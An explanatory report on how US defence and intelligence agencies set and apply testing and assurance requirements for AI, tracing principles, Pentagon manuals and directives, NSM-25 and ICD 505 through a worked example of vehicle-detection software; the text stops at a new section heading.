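# AI assurance in US national security: how presidential plans become testing requirements for defence and intelligence agencies

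## What AI assurance is and which documents can require it

AI assurance is the work of gathering and updating the evidence that justifies confidence that an AI system performs as required, securely and within the law. It begins before anyone uses the system and continues for as long as it is in use. In the United States, it particularly concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies, which already use AI in analysis, cyber defence, translation and mission planning. Since 2020, presidents, Congress and agency heads have written many documents about how these bodies should test their AI. Some of these documents are binding on test offices and others are only advisory, and a new president can withdraw many of them.

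*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Staff of the Pentagon's AI office, the research corporation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the paper. The definition allows for some risk because no system is free of it, so an official has to decide how much to accept. Confidence in a system for one use does not carry over to another, because the definition covers only use within the defined scope. Assurance can also lapse, because it has to hold throughout the system's life.

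In their scheme the evidence goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated claim about the system is true. They want a single argument because the Pentagon's existing reviews are separate. A penetration-testing team may test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses without feeding it doctored images, and a safety board may confirm that the machinery is reliable without checking what those images would make the robot do. The robot can then pass both reviews and still be vulnerable to doctored images. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives an example from office work: an AI tool with access to a whole database can work as designed and still fail, by summarising documents for a user who has no clearance to read them.

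### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Most of the evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation, which officials call TEVV. People often use the four words loosely. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards institute in the Department of Commerce, proposes distinctions between them. Evaluation is the broadest term and means finding out whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is a way to evaluate by measuring something with a fixed, repeatable procedure. Verification is evaluation against the specification the developers built the system to meet. Validation is evaluation against the use that somebody actually has for the system.

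Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs helps show the differences. The Pentagon has had a similar system, Maven, since 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

Suppose that testers cut a set of photographs into 10,000 tiles, of which 200 contain a vehicle. The software flags 180 tiles and is right about 150 of them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, defines three measures that apply here:

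- Accuracy is the share of all tiles that the software classifies correctly: (150 + 9,770) / 10,000, or 99.2%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 150 / 180, or about 83%.
- Recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds: 150 / 200, or 75%.

The high accuracy figure means little, because software that never flagged anything would score 98%. A requirement that the system be "accurate" therefore leaves the tester much to decide.

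The software passes verification if the contract asked for recall of at least 70% on clear daylight photographs like the ones in this test. But if the analysts who will use it are looking for trucks under camouflage nets in winter, and recall on those pictures is 30%, the software fails validation even though it meets its specification. As NIST points out, validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, and a developer may lack both. Evaluation covers the whole judgement, including whether 50 missed tiles matter, which depends on whether a person also checks the pictures the software did not flag.

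The choice of photographs matters as much as the choice of measure. Under the Department of Defense manual, developers train the model on a training dataset and adjust its settings on a validation dataset ("validation" here does not have NIST's meaning). They share a test dataset with the testers, who also hold an independent test dataset that they do not show to the developers. The independent dataset must have no instance in common with the other sets, and it must contain examples unlike those on which the model trained. Without it, a good score could mean only that the developers had fitted the model to the test data they had seen.

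After the software enters service, snow may fall, a new camera may replace the old one, or an adversary may repaint its trucks. As the pictures drift away from those used in the tests, the old scores no longer describe the system's performance. The manual therefore tells test organisations to enable timely detection of this drift and to support monitoring in the field, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Kapusta and colleagues also hold that a declaration of assurance is valid only as long as the checks continue.

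The vehicle finder is a relatively easy example. The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and it does not apply to generative AI, which includes chatbots and most of today's agents. The operational test office put off procedures for those systems until the methods matured. NIST acknowledges that nobody can in general prove formally how a large model will behave, that many findings will be probabilities, and that some requirements are hard to turn into anything a tester can measure. In August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public for comments on how to define the four terms.

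### The offices involved

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, a name for both the official and the office) has the main responsibility for AI across the department. GAO reports that the CDAO answered directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the operational test office, which oversees trials under realistic conditions and wrote the manual described above. The director is also the Secretary's senior adviser on such trials, as Alexander noted in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

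The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common policy for the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is both an intelligence agency and part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. Its director also serves as National Manager for national security systems, the computer systems used for military and intelligence missions. The Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come from many agencies, writes security policy for those systems.

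On the civilian side, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issues management rules to federal agencies. NIST writes standards and measurement methods, which are mostly voluntary. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on how to evaluate advanced models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a CAISI draft on testing language models as a set of voluntary practices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. It can recommend changes but cannot compel them, so in its October 2026 report it asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out recommendations that GAO had already made.

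### The documents in order of force

The table lists the kinds of document from strongest to weakest, except that Pentagon issuances and intelligence policies are parallel, and neither outranks the other.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone it covers, including the president's departments | Congress repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |
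| Executive order | The president | Executive branch agencies | This president or a later one revokes it |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The officials and agencies that it directs | This president or a later one rescinds it |
| OMB memorandum | The director of OMB | Federal agencies within its stated scope | OMB rescinds or replaces it |
| Pentagon directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, with an exception for some office charters | All parts of the Pentagon to which it applies | The Pentagon cancels or reissues it |
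| Pentagon instruction or manual | Senior officials such as the under secretaries; their principal deputies may also sign manuals | All parts of the Pentagon to which it applies | The responsible office cancels or reissues it |
| IC Standard | Officials whom the Director of National Intelligence designates | The intelligence agencies | ODNI or the responsible official rescinds or replaces it |
| Guidebook or toolkit | The office that wrote it | Nobody, unless a rule or contract requires its use | The office withdraws or rewrites it |

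A statute is the hardest of these to undo, but Congress often uses one to require a policy and lets others decide what the policy says. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on federal use of AI. In April 2025 OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced the previous administration's memorandum with a new one, without any change in the law.

Executive orders and presidential memoranda differ mostly in form. The government has to publish executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, while a memorandum may go unpublished there and may have classified parts. Either can end abruptly. With one sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance". Like most such texts, NSPM-11 applies only as far as existing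 law and available funding allow, and it gives no outsider a right to sue if an agency ignores it.

Below the presidential level, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the rules for Pentagon policy documents. A directive assigns responsibilities in no more than 12 pages (office charters may run longer) and contains no procedures. An instruction sets policy in one official's field, and a manual gives the detailed steps. The senior officials who may sign an instruction include the director of operational test and evaluation and the under secretaries, but not the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (CDAO). An instruction from the CDAO's office would therefore apparently now need the signature of the under secretary above it.

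Issuing or reissuing one of these documents normally takes 160 working days, or 192 with an optional early legal review, after the responsible office has drafted and agreed the text. Cancelling one takes 51. Presidents set shorter deadlines. In NSPM-11, Trump allowed 90 calendar days, or about 64 weekdays, for an updated directive on autonomous weapons. That is too short for the normal process, but the department can speed up a document that the president or the Secretary has made a priority. For urgent matters, it can also issue a temporary document called a directive-type memorandum, which takes 91 working days and lapses after two years unless the department extends it.

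The Secretary can bypass the issuance process by signing a policy memorandum. The public can read these memorandums on the Department of War's directives website only if an office obtains separate approval to release them. An outsider looking for the Pentagon's requirements for its testers may therefore find the manual but miss a memorandum that changed the policy behind it.

The intelligence agencies have a similar hierarchy of documents. Under ODNI's 2009 directive *Intelligence Community Policy System*, since amended, the Director of National Intelligence signs directives, a deputy signs the policy guidance that carries them out, and designated officials sign IC Standards, which contain the specific procedures and specifications. All three types of document must be consistent with law and presidential directives, and each agency then writes its own internal rules. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence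 Community Directives*, has carried a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

How much a change of president affects the lower documents depends on where they get their authority. The operational test office issued its AI manual under two Pentagon directives and an instruction, which are based on sections of Title 10 of the US Code, the body of law on the armed forces. The manual's references include no presidential memorandum on AI, so the end of NSM-25 did not by itself cancel any part of it. This protection is only partial, because Pentagon offices must check every year that their documents agree with "the policies of the current administration" and start updating or cancelling any that do not.

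The last group of documents, guidebooks and toolkits, offers advice. According to a 2025 presentation by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and software, instructions and manuals cover what the department requires, and guidebooks cover how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for example, covers how to test systems during development. But advice can affect mandatory testing when a rule refers to it. The 2024 manual makes the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI part of the operational evaluation and refers testers to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit for the specifics. A change to the toolkit could therefore change what a mandatory evaluation contains without a new signature on the manual.

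An "action plan" has no fixed place in this order. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 and which includes proposals on AI assurance, consists largely of "recommended policy actions". Recommendations are what the president's staff would like agencies to do. Agencies have reason to follow them, because the president appoints their heads, proposes their budgets and can turn a recommendation into an order. Until that happens, an agency that does nothing has broken no rule. NSPM-11, by contrast, opens with the president's constitutional and legal authority and the words "I hereby direct", then gives named officials tasks with deadlines.

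### Where the civilian rules stop

The main rulebook for AI in the civilian government is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, which Vought signed in April 2025. It requires minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when an agency deploys it. An agency that cannot properly reduce the risk must stop using the system. The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system.

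The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines a national security system by what the system does. The definition covers systems used for intelligence work, weapons, the command of military forces or secret communications related to national security, and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions. It also covers systems that handle information classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy. Routine business systems, such as payroll and personnel systems, do not count merely because a military office runs them.

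Whether OMB's M-25-21 applies therefore depends on how the software is used, regardless of who made or bought it. It applies when a civilian disaster agency runs the vehicle finder to count stranded cars after a flood, but not when an intelligence agency runs the same program on a classified network to count tanks. The Pentagon has both kinds of use, and the memorandum covers its ordinary administrative AI, with some exceptions.

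The split has a practical basis, since civilian rules rely on public strategies and inventories of AI uses, neither of which a spy agency could publish in full. In a footnote, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) states that agencies must still manage the excluded systems' risks under other policy, and it gives three examples: the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, ODNI's AI ethics principles, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Only the directive belongs to the Pentagon's or ODNI's formal series of binding policies, so these documents covered the excluded systems poorly. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB to write a governance policy for AI in these systems, as close to the civilian rules as was appropriate.

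### What reaches the tester

A binding rule can still give little help to the people who must apply it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical conventional software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software. They assessed whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for each document and decision required of a programme office. Support was consistent for modular design and general cybersecurity, but weak or missing for governing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and handling drift.

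An acquisition office may have to consult twenty documents. The five specifically about AI are all supplements to the main acquisition rules, so each office interprets them in its own way. The exercise covered only the planning of hypothetical programmes, so it cannot show what real offices do. It does identify a weak point in the handling of retraining and drift, which determine whether last year's test results for the vehicle finder still apply.

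A president can order that military AI be reliable. Someone lower in the government then has to define "reliable" in terms that can be tested, such as a required recall rate, a set of photographs the developers have never seen, and a minimum score for keeping the software in service. Several offices handle the order along the way, and any of them may make it more specific, delay it, or let it lapse when the administration changes. The history since 2020 shows what happens to a requirement as it passes from a presidential document to a tester.

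## From ethical principles to the first presidential memorandum, 2020 to January 2025

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and its later rules on testing AI refer to them. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, developed the principles over 15 months and consulted AI specialists, current and former officials and the public, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The principles apply both in combat and outside it. The table pairs each one with a check that a tester might make on the vehicle-finding software described above.

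| Principle | What the department committed itself to | A possible check on the vehicle finder |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for the AI | Does a named person review each flag before anyone acts on it? |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Is recall much lower in some regions, or for some types of vehicle? |
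| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and methods | Do the records show which photographs trained the current version? |
| Reliable | Every capability has explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance inside those uses throughout its life | What is recall on pictures typical of the defined use, and what is it after each update? |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it | Can an operator switch it off, and how long does that take? |

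The checks in the last column are illustrations. The principles contain no measures or minimum scores, and only the one on reliability mentions testing. A tester who has to show that software is "equitable", for instance, must first know which groups or conditions to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, judged that the principles had advanced the department's thinking but were not enough to put responsible AI into practice from development to operations.

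### The Responsible AI programme

The department's next step was administrative. In the memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, the Department of Defense (2021) committed itself to turning the principles into processes. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks argued in it that a trusted ecosystem would strengthen military capabilities as well as build confidence among users and the public. She set out six tenets:

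- Governance: each part of the department needs structures for oversight and accountability.
- Warfighter trust: troops need training, and the department needs a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition life cycle: staff need tools and guidance for managing risk from design through purchase to use.
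- Requirements validation: Responsible AI belongs in the formal statements of what the armed forces want a system to do.
- Ecosystem: the department should work with industry, universities and allies.
- Workforce: the department has to recruit, train and keep people who can do all this.

The tenets on trust and on requirements matter most to testers, who can verify a principle only if someone has written it into the requirements.

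In June 2022 the department published its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which divided the tenets into 64 separate streams of work, called lines of effort, and assigned them to offices. CSET singled out agreeing on standard language and definitions for the characteristics of responsible AI as a foundation for the other tasks. If one test team takes "robust" to mean that the vehicle finder copes with snow, and another takes it to mean that the software resists doctored images, nobody can compare their results.

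The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing defines it as a centralised process, managed by the CDAO, for identifying, tracking and improving how well AI projects follow the principles. The toolkit supplies assessments, tools and records for every stage of a product's life. A project team can complete the assessments and keep records for a tester to inspect later.

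### The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

The principles, set out in a memorandum, gained more force when the department included them in a formal directive on weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Hicks approved on 25 January 2023, replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 strategy and pathway. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen.

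The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests during development and under operational conditions. Together with training and tactics, the results must give sufficient confidence on three points. The weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. It has to finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. It also has to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radar stations within ten kilometres during the next half hour. Testers have to find out what the drone does if the half hour ends while it is diving at a target, or if the enemy puts out decoys.

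Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. One requirement in the Department of Defense's public summary of the directive is that the weapon has demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

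Exemptions from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by striking objects rather than people. The directive as a whole does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the vehicle finder on an unarmed drone, even if an officer used the pictures to aim artillery.

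An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, a drone approved for attacking radar stations in open desert would need two new approvals before it could attack trucks in towns.

The Department of Defense directive also required the research under secretary and the CDAO to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the pathway. The department thus recognised in a binding document, three years after adopting the principles, that testers could not use them as they stood. The research under secretary also had to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. The operational test director was responsible for test standards, including those for retesting a weapon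 after changes and for collecting data once it was in the field.

Critics thought that the revision changed too little. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that it kept the 2012 phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Changing the phrase would have been very significant, he wrote, because it was central to the American position in United Nations talks (Scharre, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but still considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

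Outsiders also could not tell whether the senior review created by the 2012 directive was strict, or whether it had ever taken place. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official was asked whether any had done so since and would not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch.

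### How testers are supposed to proceed

The detailed test guidance came in 2024. In May the CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks, covering the AI model itself, its integration with other systems, its integration with human users, and operational testing. Each addresses a different place where a system can fail. For example, a vehicle finder may score well on stored photographs, but lose detail when it runs on a drone's live video, and then send an analyst more alerts than anyone can check. Even if it avoids these problems, it may not help a unit find trucks in time.

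The operational test office issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024, along with a new general instruction on operational testing and companion manuals on software, survivability and test plans. To see how the procedures in Manual 5000.101 work, suppose that the army wants to put the vehicle finder on a small reconnaissance drone.

Testers need to know the conditions in which the drone will fly. The Department of Defense manual requires the independent test dataset to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and to represent real operations. Testers can use these scenarios to work out which seasons, altitudes, cameras and kinds of camouflage to include. They must also identify conditions that could push the software outside its expected limits, including data that an adversary has corrupted, and prioritise test cases accordingly.

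Four seasons, three altitudes, three kinds of camouflage and two cameras give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The manual suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between conditions. Twelve well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, such as winter with netting or high altitude with the older camera. This smaller set relies on the assumption that failures come from one or two conditions at a time. All 12 tests could miss a fault that appears only in winter, at high altitude and under netting.

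Testers assess the risk an error would pose to the users and the mission, and use the result to help decide what and how much to test. A missed truck may cause a delay if the drone only helps a convoy choose a road, but a false report may lead to somebody's death if a battery fires on the vehicles the drone reports.

Before the army signs a contract, the test organisations are to work with the programme manager on terms that give the testers access to the developer's training data, models and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own results. Without such terms, a company may regard all this as its property. By then the programme manager also has to set up a trusted agent, who works with the testers to develop and maintain the test data and to withhold the reserved part from the developers.

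The programme then needs a written test strategy. It must contain a data card, which describes a dataset's origin, collection and labelling, and a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance. The strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the programme will add others that suit the mission. It must also cover how people and machines work together, system safety, and alignment with the five ethical principles.

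Testers need to check that the test data are good enough before they trust any score. The manual gives two examples of how to measure this. One is how similar the test data are to the training data, because a high score on nearly identical data is little evidence of how the drone will perform in unfamiliar conditions. The other is how closely the test data match the place where the drone will work, including whether the same combinations of features occur in both.

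Tests of the model on its own may follow. They should account for chance, because training a model twice on the same photographs can produce two different models, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Test plans must therefore state when and how often the developer trains the model, and whether training continues during the test.

Testers then evaluate the complete system. Developers may have to compress a model to fit it on a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may miss vehicles that the original found. Testers also measure operators' workload and check whether they can predict and interpret what the software does, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. A recall rate of 75% may be tolerable when analysts know which pictures the software handles badly, but it is more dangerous when they assume that an unflagged road is empty.

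Other tests simulate enemy attacks. The manual requires survivability tests to include data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), evasion (deceiving the system into a wrong result), interrogation (querying the system to obtain information) and extraction of information. An evasion test for the drone might involve painting patterns on truck roofs until the software stops recognising the trucks.

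During the tests, teams must use automation as far as possible, record unexpected outcomes and gather evidence across the full range of operating conditions. They then judge whether a unit with the drone can accomplish its mission (operational effectiveness), whether troops can use and maintain it in practice (suitability), and how well it withstands attack. If the system is a weapon, they also assess its lethality.

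Testing continues after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system and a list of measures to repeat as sensors, data and threats change. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests. In the earlier example, about 17% of the software's flags were wrong. The army might decide to retest whenever that share passes 25% in a month, or whenever the drone gets a new camera. The independent test dataset should also grow to include conditions nobody expected at the start.

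The manual is much more specific than the principles, but it leaves major decisions to others. It sets no minimum recall for any purpose, so the performance needed depends on each programme's requirements. It makes tests of the drone's complete system compulsory, but for the model alone it lists what tests "may include". The operational test director can approve exceptions for programmes that the director's office oversees. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

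Some of the ethical terms also remained vague. The glossary of the Department of Defense manual defines "equitable" AI as fair and unbiased in operation. This is stricter than the 2020 promise to take deliberate steps against unintended bias because it describes a result rather than an effort, but the definition includes no way to measure that result. The definition of "reliable" improved more, adding consistent and accurate outputs, tolerance of errors and quick recovery from interruptions, all of which testers can measure.

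### The intelligence agencies' parallel principles

In July 2020 ODNI published the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* and a longer *AI Ethics Framework*. The six principles commit the intelligence agencies to respect the law and act with integrity, to be transparent and accountable, and to be objective and equitable. They also call for human-centred development, secure and resilient systems, and decisions informed by science and technology.

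The accompanying framework consists mainly of questions for people who buy, build or use AI, covering the system's purpose, legal duties, human judgement, bias, testing, version control, documentation and periodic review. ODNI presented the questions as a guide rather than a checklist, since some would not apply to every system. An analyst's office could therefore consider the testing section carefully and still decide for itself how many tests to run. The agencies had no public equivalent of the Pentagon's manual, and ODNI did not include adherence to its ethics guidance in a directive on AI until January 2025.

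### NSM-25 and its Framework

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, brought military and intelligence AI policy together on 24 October 2024 and remained in force until June 2026. Most of its detailed rules on the government's own use of AI appeared in a companion document issued the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The Framework was to cover federal uses of AI as a component of a national security system, and the civilian rules were to cover all other federal uses. The Framework applied to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and any other agency with AI in national security systems.

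Its list of prohibitions named nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to target people solely for exercising constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Other prohibitions applied only under certain conditions. For example, an agency could circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output if it warned readers clearly enough.

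The Framework placed "high-impact" uses below prohibited ones. In these uses, the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were high-impact, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when that could affect the person's liberty. Agencies could add categories to both the prohibited and high-impact lists. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

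For high-impact AI, an agency had to follow a set of minimum practices before using the system, whether the system was new or already in service. It began with a written assessment of purpose, benefits and risks:

- The agency had to show, with figures or a reasoned analysis, that it expected a benefit and that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.
- It had to identify the ways in which the AI could fail and any further measures to reduce the risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks that remained, it should not use the AI.
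- It had to assess whether the data were fit for the purpose. Where a company would not hand over its training data, the agency had to obtain a sufficient description instead.

Next, the agency had to test the system in a realistic setting and confirm that it would work as intended. If it did not pass, the agency should not use it. To the extent practicable, people outside the development team also had to evaluate the system. Other practices covered harmful bias, operator training, and "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing the system, and people had to review periodically whether the setting or the risks had changed.

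An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and ODNI were to publish the total number of waivers every year. Outsiders would have had few other ways to measure how often agencies departed from the rules, though the totals would not have shown which rules were waived or why.

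Agencies had 180 days to begin following the practices. The deadline was 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so his administration could not oversee the first full application of its rules.

### The rule on AI casualty estimates

One of the Framework's prohibitions included a testing requirement. Before a strike, military staff estimate how many civilians it may kill and what else it may destroy. An agency could not use AI to make these estimates, or to identify whether noncombatants were present, unless it rigorously tested and assured the system within well-defined uses and over the system's whole life. Trained personnel responsible for such estimates also had to oversee the work with appropriate judgement and care.

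Both conditions come almost directly from the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The testing condition repeats the main terms of the "reliable" principle, and the oversight condition repeats those of the "responsible" principle. A commitment the Pentagon had made about its own conduct thus became a presidential limit on a specific use of AI. A chief AI officer could not waive this rule, because the waiver power covered only the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

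To apply the rule, a test team would first have to define the software's use, because estimating the number of people in isolated farmhouses from overhead video is a different task from doing so for blocks of flats. The team would then have to choose a measure of error. Suppose it tries the software on 100 buildings for which it knows the true number of occupants. The software is right about 90 of them and misses five people in each of the other ten. The average undercount is only half a person per building, but in one case out of ten the commander would decide on a strike without knowing about five people. A useful requirement would therefore have to limit the frequency of large errors as well as the average error.

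The true numbers are hard to obtain. Testers can stage exercises with volunteers or run simulations, but people in a war may behave differently. Records of past strikes may be incomplete in the cases where an estimate was badly wrong. Old test results lose their value as people flee a town or refugees arrive, so the requirement to test throughout the system's life would be especially hard to meet here.

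An officer with ten seconds to approve an estimate is formally overseeing it, but has little chance of catching a mistake. The rule did not define "rigorous", set an acceptable error, or specify how much training or time the officer needed. The Pentagon would have had to settle these points in its own procedures. Even so, the rule barred the agency from using the software for this purpose without evidence from tests.

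### ICD 505 and the change of administration

The intelligence agencies needed their own policy to carry out NSM-25. Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* on 17 January 2025, three days before the end of the Biden administration. Its listed legal authorities are the National Security Act of 1947, a 2022 law on intelligence, and Executive Order 12333, the long-standing presidential order on intelligence activities. NSM-25 is not listed, but much of the directive's content depends on it.

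According to its text, the directive "advances the goals and direction" of NSM-25 and the Framework. Agencies must carry out impact assessments consistent with both documents and manage risk under a common framework that includes at least the restrictions and minimum practices from the two documents. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, the directive kept its legal authority, but these provisions then referred to a withdrawn memorandum.

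The directive creates a chief AI officer for the intelligence community (IC) and requires every agency to appoint one of its own within 30 days. The community-wide officer is accountable for carrying out the directive and can issue IC Standards. That officer also leads a council of the agencies' AI officers and decides what goes into a common registry of AI models.

Each agency's AI officer must have the authority to speak for the agency on AI and enough expertise to do the job. The officer oversees each system until the agency retires it, and sets up processes for handling unexpected or inaccurate outputs. Anyone who wants to test one of the agency's AI systems by attacking it needs the officer's approval first. If a planned change to the agency's AI could seriously disrupt another agency's work, the officer must notify the community-wide officer at least 30 days in advance.

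The AI officer also has to decide whether each system could reveal or recreate classified information it has processed. If it could, its outputs normally carry the highest classification of any data it has been exposed to. For example, if a translation tool fine-tuned on top secret documents could reveal their contents, even its translations of ordinary newspaper articles might be classified top secret, unless other classification guidance permitted a lower marking. This gives agencies a practical reason to test for such leaks. The ODNI directive leaves the community-wide officer to develop guidance on how to judge whether a system could leak information.

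The directive's general testing requirements are brief. Agencies must check for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or as often as each agency decides is necessary, and must audit their AI "periodically". An agency could comply by testing once a week or once a year, depending on standards that ODNI had yet to write. AI that the public can use free of charge, on the same terms and without modification, is exempt from most of the directive, but not from the common risk framework.

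The new administration soon amended the directive. ODNI described the changes as technical and attributed them to three executive orders of 20 January 2025, two of which concerned diversity programmes and what the administration called gender ideology. The third, Executive Order 14148, revoked many of Biden's orders. The amended *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) no longer mentions the intelligence community's diversity chief, who had been responsible for helping to ensure compliance with laws on discrimination and accessibility, and for coordinating work on unintended bias with the AI officers.

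The amendment removed one official for testers to consult but left their duties the same. The amended text still prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias and still calls mitigating unintended bias critical to faster adoption. The rules on testing, audits, waivers and the model registry did not change, nor did the references to NSM-25. The text also kept a mention of chief AI officers appointed under Biden's Executive Order 14110, although Trump had revoked that order through Executive Order 14148, one of the three orders on which the amendment relied.

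### Faster adoption or delay

Officials who built this system presented testing as a way to use AI sooner. The Department of Defense reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2020, expected the country that successfully implemented AI principles to lead in AI for many years. The ODNI directive likewise treats governance and oversight as means to accelerate adoption. The reasoning is that commanders will not use a tool they do not trust, and that a visible failure can set back similar tools for years. The argument is plausible, but it depends on commanders receiving test results while the tested version is still in use.

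Others worried about the time and money that testing takes. CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems to make testing more efficient. An uncrewed vehicle that fails on a test range can be expensive, but it does not endanger a pilot. CNAS also favoured revising the measures during testing, because systems with good technical scores may not perform well in operations. These criticisms concerned how the Pentagon tested, and they are compatible with the supporters' case. Even if the tests are sound, troops will always have old software if the army needs six months to approve each update of the vehicle finder and the developer issues one every month.

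On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's revoked order on AI and to prepare an action plan within 180 days.

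## The 2025 Action Plan and its assurance recommendations

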